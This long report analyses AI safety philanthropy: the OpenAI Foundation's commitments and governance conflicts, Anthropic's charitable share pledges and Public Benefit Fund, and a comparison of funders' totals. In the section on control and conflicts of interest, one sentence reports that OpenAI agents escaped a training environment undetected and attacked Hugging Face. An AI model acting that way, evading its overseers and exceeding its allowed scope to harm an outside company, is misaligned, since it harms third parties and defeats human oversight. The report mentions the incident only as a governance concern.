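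Nearly all the foundation's wealth depends on one company, as the FTX Future Fund's did. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. But the foundation's stake in OpenAI would have to lose about 87% of its March value to be worth less than $25 billion. A smaller fall could still hurt research groups, because the foundation has no deadline and could respond by spreading its giving over more years.

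### How much it has committed and paid

The Foundation was a tiny grantmaker until recently. In 2024 it had one employee and gave out $7,610,333, up from $2.6 million in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. It received only $4,433 in contributions and about $687,000 in investment income in 2024, so most of the grant money came from its savings. About a quarter of the grant money went to AI safety, through the grants to the AI Safety Fund and Berkeley.

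| Date | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Paid |
| 2025 | about $41 million | Granted |
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Commitment with no timetable |
| March 2026 | at least $1 billion over the next year | Pledge, counting partly towards the $25 billion |
| About April to early December 2026 | $1 billion | Commitments approved |
| By early December 2026 | several hundred million dollars | Paid |

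The Foundation's large funding commitments began with OpenAI's restructuring. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, announced the $25 billion commitment (Taylor, 2025). He did not say how the Foundation would divide the money between health and AI resilience or when it would spend it. In a footnote to a June 2026 essay, the Foundation said only that it expected to invest the money "in the years ahead".

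The Foundation first gave a timeframe for its spending in March 2026, when Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. This sum also covers jobs and community programmes, which were not part of the October commitment, so less than $1 billion may count towards the $25 billion. Even if all of it counted, the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil the commitment at $1 billion a year.

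The newest totals suggest that the Foundation is ahead of the March schedule. On 4 December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in funding commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It attributed the figures to the Foundation's latest tax filing, but that filing covers 2025, so they may have come from the Foundation separately. Some of the $1 billion may also be budgeted for programmes that have not yet chosen recipients, rather than committed in signed grant agreements.

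The Foundation ended 2024 with total assets of $14.7 million, which would not have covered its grants for 2025, let alone those for 2026, so it must have raised cash since then. Taylor did not explain in either announcement where the cash would come from.

### Disease, jobs, community groups and cities

Most of the money the Foundation has publicly assigned is for purposes other than AI safety. Its 2025 grants went almost entirely to community groups. That December it awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, 2025). Its other grants that year totaled about $0.5 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* records no AI safety grants from the Foundation in 2025.

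The table shows the larger sums it announced between April and October 2026.

| Purpose | Amount | What the Foundation announced |
|---|---|---|
| Disease research | $100 million | Its first life sciences grants, in April |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | A programme of grants, partnerships and its own projects |
| AI resilience | over $130 million | Grants it was still finalising in June |
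| Community groups | $50 million | 163 recipients, named in October |
| City services | $50 million | A partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation |

These sums total about $580 million, of which 22% is for AI resilience. AI safety's share is smaller, because resilience also covers work such as research on how chatbots affect teenagers. The table does not include about $420 million of the approved $1 billion, and some of that could be for safety.

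The April grants were for using AI against Alzheimer's disease (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). The health programme also plans to help create public datasets and look for treatments for other deadly diseases that receive little funding. The jobs programme will study AI's effects on employment, help people who are losing work, and look for fairer ways to share the economic gains. According to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, the Foundation will run some of these projects itself and is interested in using AI to model how economies may change.

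The community grants grew out of advice from a temporary outside board that OpenAI convened in 2025. The board, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and consulting communities about how AI affected them. OpenAI responded with the $50 million People-First AI Fund. After the December awards, it completed the fund with another $9.5 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

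The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second $50 million round, for social services, arts organisations and local journalism. Its grants average about $307,000, up from about $195,000 in the first round. Recipients may spend the money as they choose and do not have to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI set stricter terms for its own grants on teenage development.

According to the Rockefeller Foundation, community groups could apply for the first wave through an open call, and cities can propose projects through another. AI safety researchers have no such route and have to wait for the OpenAI Foundation's staff to approach them.

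### The four parts of AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation in March 2026 to run its AI resilience programme, which then covered effects on young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. By June the programme had added cybersecurity, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

The biological work favours defences that do not require knowing the pathogen in advance, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. A vaccine against one virus would do little against a different one designed with AI. The programme also aims to make the materials and expertise for a biological weapon harder to acquire, and to detect new outbreaks earlier.

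Zaremba expects to spend heavily on cybersecurity grants for important institutions that cannot afford good defences. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software, but large companies can pay for the repairs themselves. The team is also preparing for security problems that more advanced AI may cause.

Model safety, the part closest to AI safety in the usual sense, covers independent organisations that evaluate models, public systems for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment research. The work on young people will begin with independent studies of how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. That evidence could improve products and school policies, but most of it has little to do with preventing catastrophe or loss of control.

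Zaremba justifies this wide range by pointing to how societies dealt with fire and electricity. Cities built hydrants and set up fire departments, and electricity became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now consider alignment only one part of the problem. He told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that safe models would not by themselves protect workers from losing their jobs.

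The comparison supports spending on hospitals, power grids and labour markets, which AI could disrupt even if every model did what its users wanted. It is less convincing for loss of control. Unlike fires, models might deceive people and pursue goals beyond their design, a danger that Zaremba's own essay includes. If such a model were capable enough, an emergency response might come too late. Model safety therefore needs its own budget within the programme, but the Foundation has not published one. Dividing $130 million equally among the four parts would give model safety about $33 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving has promised Redwood Research alone.

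The recipients may also still not be public. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would share details of the grants soon. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found no list of recipients as of 1 November. In the autumn, the OpenAI Foundation's news page carried posts on cities, speech technology, health data and forecasts for small farmers, but no announcement of resilience grants. The totals TMTPost reported in December were not divided by programme.

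The Bulletin estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That is nearly twice the resilience total from June, which includes work outside AI safety, so the estimate could easily be too high. But it could be about right if the Foundation has approved many more safety grants since June.

### Who chooses the grants

The Foundation has recruited from OpenAI and from older funders. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its disease research, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* found it notable that someone linked to effective altruism was helping OpenAI give away money, since many in that movement had warned of catastrophic risks from AI. But Trefethen's experience is in medicine, and his appointment probably does not affect which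 alignment researchers get grants. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, who joined the Foundation in July, has experience more relevant to those grants.

Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, leads the work with charities and civil society. In July the Foundation named Dan Wattendorf head of bio-resilience. In November, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could name only three members of the resilience team (Wattendorf, Zaremba and Divya Siddarth), though the team may have more.

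If those three handled the whole $130 million, each would be responsible for about $43 million, which is close to Muehlhauser's estimate for a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving has far more people working on AI grants, and many of them have known the field for years. The Foundation was still advertising for a programme officer for AI model safety in November, five months after it began finalising resilience grants. To increase its safety funding quickly, it will probably have to make very large grants to established organisations or rely on other funders' judgement.

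### Control and conflicts of interest

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Critics argue that they have conflicting duties, because the Foundation must put its charitable mission first while the company's investors expect a return. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the restructuring wrote a year later, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

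Some directors also have outside business interests that overlap with OpenAI's. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director of both organisations, has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He holds shares in Cerebras, as do OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the director Adam D'Angelo. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These interests give outsiders reason to want more of the directors to be independent, though they don't prove that the directors made bad decisions.

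The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict of interest. A 1% fall in OpenAI's share price would have cost it $1.4 billion at the end of 2025, more than it promised to give in the following year. Research that delayed products or led to stricter rules could cause such a fall, and the warrant makes rapid growth even more valuable to the Foundation. But a disaster involving OpenAI's models would also lower the share price, so the Foundation has a financial reason to pay for research that prevents one.

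OpenAI responds that the connection to the company is useful because keeping shares and control allows the Foundation's giving to grow with the business, and because both organisations have the same mission. Nonprofit advocates told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation, as the largest nonprofit in the country, could set a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy.

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, set out his conditions for not objecting in a memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation had a year to add a second director with no vote on the company's board, and it had to give the Safety and Security Committee enough staff and money. Bonta required only two such directors, so he accepted a Foundation board on which most members would serve both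 organisations. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general and was better for them.

The first of those directors was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The second is Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He also joined the safety committee, and both men attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Christiano has worked on alignment for years, so he adds expertise and some independence. But he and Kolter cannot outvote the other nine directors, and those nine would have to approve any use of the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors.

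Critics doubt that the safety committee is strong enough. Its members are part-time directors, and in November 2025 a coalition of critics questioned whether it had enough resources. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents had escaped from a training environment undetected and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office is investigating. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over about two years, and criticises the company for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement.

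The committee may matter more to AI safety than the grants do. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the nonprofit's finances, but that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is an equally important question. The company spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. If the Foundation used its control to move 1% of a budget that size to safety, it would redirect $192 million without selling any shares. That is more than the total of the resilience grants it was finalising in June.

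## Anthropic shares promised to charity by staff, founders and the company

Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised shares for the public good that were worth about $247 billion at the price of the company's stock market listing in November 2026. That is about ten times the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment. Staff have pledged roughly 242 million shares, which Anthropic is to match with about 550 million of its own. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, though they can change their minds. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund that it will own. Most of the staff's shares are locked up until spring 2027. Neither the founders nor the company has said how much will go to AI safety.

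### How the equity match works

Under its equity match, Anthropic adds to the shares that employees promise to charity. For employees who joined by 2024, the company adds three shares for every one promised, on up to half of their holding. For later hires, it adds one share for every one promised, on up to a quarter of their holding. About half of all employees take part, according to *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* in The New Indian Express.

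The early terms are far more generous. Suppose two employees each hold 100,000 shares and pledge as many as the match covers. At the listing price of $83, their charities would get:

Joined by 2024: 50,000 + (3 × 50,000) = 200,000 shares, or $16.6 million

Joined later: 25,000 + (1 × 25,000) = 50,000 shares, or $4.2 million

The first employee gives up twice as many shares as the second, but her charities get four times as much. She probably also has more shares to begin with, since early employees usually get larger equity grants. Early staff will therefore choose where most of this money goes.

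The match covers only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which under US tax law may not support election candidates and can lobby only within limits. An early employee who gives one share to a university laboratory can have it matched with three more, but a gift to a campaign group like Public First Action is not matched. If she thought a dollar of research and a dollar of lobbying were equally useful, her shares would therefore do four times as much good if she gave them to research.

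Other shareholders bear the cost of Anthropic's match for charitable gifts, because it adds 550 million shares and so reduces everyone else's stake by about 3%. The company makes the match in Class N stock, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Class N shares have no votes until someone sells them, when they become ordinary Class A shares, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The match therefore has little immediate effect on who controls Anthropic.

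Employees who care how Anthropic is run have a second reason to pledge, because pledging gives them some voting power. Anthropic created Class E stock, which has votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and staff together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's board.

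### Donor-advised funds and the lock-up

Much of the staff's giving will pass through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. A gift of shares to one of these funds is final. US donors avoid capital gains tax on the shares and can usually deduct their value from that year's taxable income, which gives them a reason to donate in a year when they earn a lot. But the law sets no deadline for the fund to pay a charity, and donors get no further tax benefit when it does.

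Some shares moved into donor-advised funds before the listing. Dario Amodei votes about 4.6 million of the funds' shares under irrevocable proxies, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, they were worth $384 million.

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). A lock-up prevents many employees from selling or donating most of their shares until spring 2027. After it ends, the employee still has to transfer the shares, Anthropic has to add its match, the donor-advised fund has to sell the shares, and the donor has to recommend a grant. A research group would be rash to count on this money to hire staff before the second half of 2027.

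It is also not yet known how much the shares will sell for. If the price fell to $60 by the time of the sale, the early employee's 200,000 shares would bring in $12 million instead of $16.6 million. A charity that had planned on the larger sum would be short by more than a quarter, even though the donor had kept her promise in full.

Staff had one earlier chance to raise cash, in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, Transformer reported. Buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers, apparently because many employees expected the company to become much more valuable. By the time Anthropic listed, its valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion in November.

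### The founders' pledge

All seven Anthropic co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Other outlets report the promise as 80% of their Anthropic shares, which is probably about the same amount. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fortune that the founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run.

The founders own almost equal stakes. Each was due to hold between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing, or 1.67 billion between them:

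1.67 billion × 80% × $83 = $111 billion

That is close to the Associated Press figure of $112 billion. In February, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value tripled over the next nine months because the company's valuation rose, not because the founders promised more. It would shrink if the valuation fell.

The founders' promise is less binding than an employee's gift to a donor-advised fund, because they can revoke it and it has no deadline. Anthropic also does not match it. Any of the seven founders could make part of the pledge binding by moving shares into a donor-advised fund or a foundation, as someone has already done with the shares that Dario Amodei votes.

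Founders often delay giving away shares because they would lose control of the company. Anthropic's founders do not have this reason to delay, because their combined 50.1% vote comes from a single Class F share and would not shrink if they gave away their other shares.

Each founder was also due to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing, which at $83 a share would bring in $280 million in cash before tax, or nearly $2 billion for the seven. If they gave away 80% of that, it would come to $1.6 billion, more than Coefficient Giving allocated to catastrophic risks for 2026. One founder's first gift after the listing may instead go to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that at least one of them would donate to it within weeks.

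### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the third pool, the Public Benefit Fund, on 18 October 2026, a month before the listing. The Fund is to get 5% of the company's shares, about 847 million, if stockholders approve. Reports after the listing disagree about whether the Fund has received the shares. The Associated Press described the transfer as a plan, while UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that it had happened.

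According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic planned the Fund as a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC) rather than a 501(c)(3) charity because an LLC can support more kinds of giving. For example, an LLC could make a large donation to a nonprofit or directly pay a group of people who had lost their jobs to AI.

Outsiders have less power over an LLC than over a charity. A US charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, publish a tax return and answer to state attorneys general, as OpenAI's nonprofit had to during its restructuring. A company-owned LLC has none of these duties unless its owner accepts them. A later Anthropic board might also be able to change the Fund's purpose or take the shares back, if the Fund's rules allow it.

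Those rules were not public when Anthropic announced the Fund. The company promised details of the Fund's governance in the coming months and did not say who would run it. The owner of an LLC normally chooses its managers, so Anthropic's board will probably decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, chaired by global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, elects most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the remaining seats, enough to decide who fills them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks capable of governing a company well but is not an AI safety body, and nothing in the trust's make-up suggests that it would steer the Fund towards safety research.

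The Fund can grow in two ways. Its shares may rise in price, and the board may add more of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the board could add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline in October, but UA.News later gave it as the listing price, which puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share. If the board added the full 2% at that point, the Fund's value would have grown by a factor of:

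(7% ÷ 5%) × 1.5 = 2.1

A 50% rise in the share price would therefore more than double the Fund, from about $70 billion to $148 billion. The board can decline to add anything, although Anthropic's summary on its website, "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows", makes the increase sound automatic.

Companies more often use awards like these to pay their chief executives, who get extra shares when the company's value passes certain milestones. Anthropic wrote that it was directing the equity to the public benefit instead, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*.

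The only sum linked to the Fund so far is the $200 million that Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus, and that money is for economic research rather than AI safety. UA.News calls it the Fund's first announced commitment, while The Straits Times treats it as an earlier promise that the Fund will build on.

The Fund may not provide much for AI safety work later either. Anthropic said that its own safety research, biomedical work and discounts for nonprofits have commercial as well as public value, and so will stay inside the business. The Fund is meant for things the business would not otherwise do. Grants to outside safety groups could qualify, but Anthropic's examples involved workers, donations to unnamed nonprofits and direct payments. It also ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, so any further money for groups like Public First Action would have to come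 from the company's ordinary budget.

### Where the $156 billion estimate comes from

After the listing, the news site TechCrunch estimated that about $156 billion in Anthropic shares could go to charity. The estimate covers the staff pledges, the match and the Fund, but not the founders' pledges.

It starts from a number in the prospectus. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. It owed about 84% of those at the 3-to-1 rate and the rest at 1-to-1. Working backwards gives the number of shares that employees themselves had pledged:

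550 million × 84% ÷ 3 = 154 million

550 million × 16% ÷ 1 = 88 million

154 million + 88 million = 242 million

TechCrunch then valued everything at about $95, a price the shares reached after the listing. The table repeats the sum at the listing price.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $95 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges | 242 million | $23.0 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Company match | 550 million | $52.3 billion | $45.7 billion |
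| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $80.5 billion | $70.3 billion |
| Total | 1,639 million | $155.7 billion | $136.0 billion |

A $12 difference in the share price changes the total by almost $20 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. Any pledges that employees made after September would add to the total, and any they failed to honour would reduce it.

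Not all of this sum is strictly for charity. Slightly more than half is in the Fund, which Anthropic will own and may use for payments that don't go through a charity. Individual employees will direct the rest, worth $66 billion at the listing price. Their share is the most likely to reach AI safety groups.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, this time including the founders' shares. The figures above add up to nearly that much. If 847 million shares are 5% of the company, it has about 16.9 billion shares in all. The staff pledges and match are then 4.7% of the company, the Fund is 5% and the founders' pledge is 7.9%, for a total of 17.6%. The founders' pledge is the largest of these and the easiest for its donors to withdraw.

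### What has been paid so far

Anthropic recorded $540 million of charitable contributions in 2025. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this was a non-cash expense, so Anthropic was giving shares rather than money. The expense presumably reflects the company's matching gifts, because employees' own gifts would not be a cost to Anthropic. It is small compared with the $46 billion of stock the company still has reserved, even allowing for a lower share price in 2025.

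An accounting entry is also weak evidence of what charities have received. Anthropic can record the cost of a match when it gives shares to a donor-advised fund, or once it is obliged to give them, but the charities that the donor eventually picks may wait years for the money. Sponsors of these funds generally do not publish which donor recommended which grant, so a safety group might already get part of its funding from Anthropic shares without any public record of the connection.

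Anthropic's easily traced cash gifts went to other causes. Around the time of the listing, it gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and it told TechCrunch that the money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. Its Claude Corps programme, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits, includes grants of $10,000 each to at least 400 host organisations, or at least $4 million in total, plus free credits for Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

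### Which causes the donors favour

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that most of the staff's money will go to AI safety and to organisations linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is much broader than AI safety and also covers global health and animal welfare.

Several of Anthropic's leaders have long-standing ties to effective altruism. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement, according to Transformer.

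There is less evidence about the wider staff. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. They are a tiny part of Anthropic's staff, but they could account for a disproportionate share of the giving if many of them joined early enough to get the 3-to-1 match.

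Global health charities are already preparing for more donations. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that prevent deaths from malaria and other diseases, to $1 billion. It said it expected considerably more money for such work in future. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investment this year to supply many more phones, at about $15 each, to people who lack them. GiveWell and GiveDirectly would not make such plans for money meant for AI safety, so they are competing with AI safety groups for the same donors.

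Animal charities are hopeful too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects a good deal of new support. He has met only a couple of Anthropic employees, and thinks it matters more to know the advisers who help donors plan. If he is right, a few advisory organisations will strongly influence how donors divide their money between causes.

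Some of the money will go to politics. By early 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who favour AI safety rules, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. US law caps how much a person can give directly to a candidate, so these donations cannot grow with employees' wealth, although gifts to independent campaign groups can.

Nobody has published a breakdown by cause, so any estimate of how much will go to AI safety depends heavily on assumptions. If employees gave their $66 billion evenly over ten years, with 10% going to AI safety, the field would get about $660 million a year, two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving allocated to catastrophic risks for 2026. At 2%, it would get about $130 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

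### How soon the money might arrive

Many Anthropic employees expect AI to change the world within a few years, so they may see a donation in 2040 as too late to matter. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that AI wealth comes with a sense of extreme peril and great promise, which should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, also expects them to give quickly and says they have already started. Daffy provides accounts for such donors, so he has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

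Donors at Anthropic have more help than earlier donors did. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had to build institutions to give away their fortunes. An Anthropic employee with $250,000 a year to give can join one of Coefficient Giving's funds, which already have staff, grantees and a list of unfunded proposals. Donors also have a recent precedent for starting early in Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg, who both set up their philanthropies around the time of Facebook's listing, while they were still building companies.

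Delay has a price of its own when many donors are about to arrive at once. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a great deal of money was coming to the charities he supported, his own dollars would do more good before it came. The same reasoning applies to an Anthropic employee who can give before her colleagues do. But she must also consider that her shares may rise. If they gained 50% in a year while the good done by an extra dollar fell by a third, waiting would make no difference:

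1.5 × ⅔ = 1

An employee who expects the share price to double should therefore wait to donate, unless she thinks a dollar given to the best opportunities will by then do less than half as much good. Employees who turned down buyers in February evidently expected large gains. Many of the staff are confident in Anthropic, which is a reason to hold the shares, but also believe that powerful AI is near, which is a reason to give them away soon.

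Soskis finds that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, despite many promises. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, mostly because they are busy and have too many options. He still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, raises the possibility of "value drift", in which people who promised to give come to care less about it. A donor-advised fund protects against this only after the shares have been transferred to it.

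Even willing donors may find it hard to spend money well. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the Alignment Project's backers, warned that philanthropic money does not automatically get put to use. The shortage of experienced grantmakers in AI safety already limits Coefficient Giving, and new donors will be looking for the same people. Shorb sympathises with future billionaires whom every fundraiser wants to contact, and says his organisation has tried to approach them gently.

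Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Her figure covers all causes and several companies, and the Associated Press called it "napkin math". It counts what people have said they will give, with no reduction for the lock-up or the donors' other plans.

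### Donors who own shares in the company

Employees who give away Anthropic shares usually keep some, so their own wealth still depends on the company's value. They could lose money from research that led governments to delay new models, or from campaigns for strict rules. Transformer quotes a forum user's prediction that such donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and will favour charities whose work suits the industry.

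The match makes the problem harder to avoid, even for someone who does not care about being rich. The early employee with 100,000 shares keeps 50,000 for herself, while 200,000 go to her charities. If a pause in AI development halved the $83 share price before any of these shares were sold, she would lose $2.1 million and her charities would lose $8.3 million. She could sincerely conclude that Anthropic's growth is good for the world because of what it will pay for, a conclusion that would also suit her employer.

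Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic, is an example of how close the interests of funders and the company are. He is married to Daniela Amodei, whose disclosed holding includes his options and stock units. He led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, and has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He may well be right, since companies are more likely to adopt such measures, but critics see motivated reasoning. An employee who accepted his argument would also have no reason to fund work that might hold Anthropic back.

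On this view, the groups most likely to gain are those that test models, study alignment or design rules that companies can accept. Groups that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would get little. Some groups would decline the money because their rules forbid gifts from the staff of companies they assess.

The political gifts are evidence on the other side, because Anthropic employees gave money to help elect Bores and Wiener, who want more regulation of AI companies. The sums were small, though, and neither candidate based his campaign on halting AI development. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic if employees spent their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. But he doubts that they can resist its competitive pressures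 unless the whole industry becomes accountable.

Selling the shares would remove part of the conflict. Once the lock-up ends, a donor-advised fund can sell its Anthropic stock and diversify, so a fall in Anthropic's share price would no longer reduce the money available for grants. Donors who expect the price to keep rising will be reluctant to sell. The Public Benefit Fund has even more reason to keep its shares, because when Anthropic's value rises it gains on both the shares it already has and any the board adds.

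Selling their Anthropic shares would not change how the donors think. Many staff at AI safety organisations already share a worldview with Anthropic's employees, and billions of dollars from those employees would make it more prominent. The donors could instead correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots, as it has asked new donors to do, by choosing grants themselves or hiring advisers with different views. But the easiest option for a busy engineer is to let Coefficient Giving decide.

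## How much each source gives, and whether philanthropy's share has fallen

Coefficient Giving made about 72% of the AI safety grants that outsiders can count for 2025. If every funder gives what it plans to in 2026, that share will fall to about 54%, even though Coefficient Giving will more than double its giving. Much of the fall depends on money that other funders have planned but not yet reported paying. Nearly all of those funders are also philanthropies, since government budgets for this work have barely changed.

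### Adding up the funders

The fullest public count is in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the online funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. It gives no totals, but its 13 rows add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
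| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 1% |
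| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 1% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 8 | under 1% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | under 1% | 4 | under 1% |
| Total | 566.2 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's total grows 2.4-fold between the two years, while everyone else's combined total grows more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for most of the change in shares. Longview and Macroscopic more than triple their giving, but their shares hardly change because the field's total also more than triples. Astralis appears to be a newcomer only because the Bulletin has no 2025 figure for it; it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025.

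According to an earlier edition of the Bulletin, all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been funding AI safety for a long time, and AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from funders new to the subject. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to one of the newer programmes, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin.

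The year 2025 may also be a misleading starting point. In 2023 Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million, most of it for the same purpose. If they had been the only two funders, Coefficient Giving's share would have been:

46 ÷ (46 + 33) = 58%

There were other funders, so Coefficient Giving's real share was probably lower. The 2023 figures use a different counting method, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that its share rose between 2023 and 2025. A share of 54% in 2026 would return it to roughly its 2023 level.

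### Problems with the count

The 2025 column mostly records grants that funders have already made, while the 2026 column mixes grants with targets, plans and guesses. Funders don't always carry out their plans. For example, the Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. It seems never to have given the money, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

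The Bulletin's estimate that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety is the least certain of the large entries. It is nearly twice the resilience grants the Foundation was finalising in June. It also exceeds the nearly $200 million the Foundation had paid out across all its programmes by late September, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting cited in the Bulletin.

The $40 million figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications. Manifund runs a second database, Trace, which puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million. Manifund can itemise only 9% of what it estimates the fund has given since 2023, and it describes such totals as best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

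Some money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million into its own successor. These overlaps are too small to matter much. Entirely removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the 2026 column would cut the total by $68 million and raise Coefficient Giving's share to 56%.

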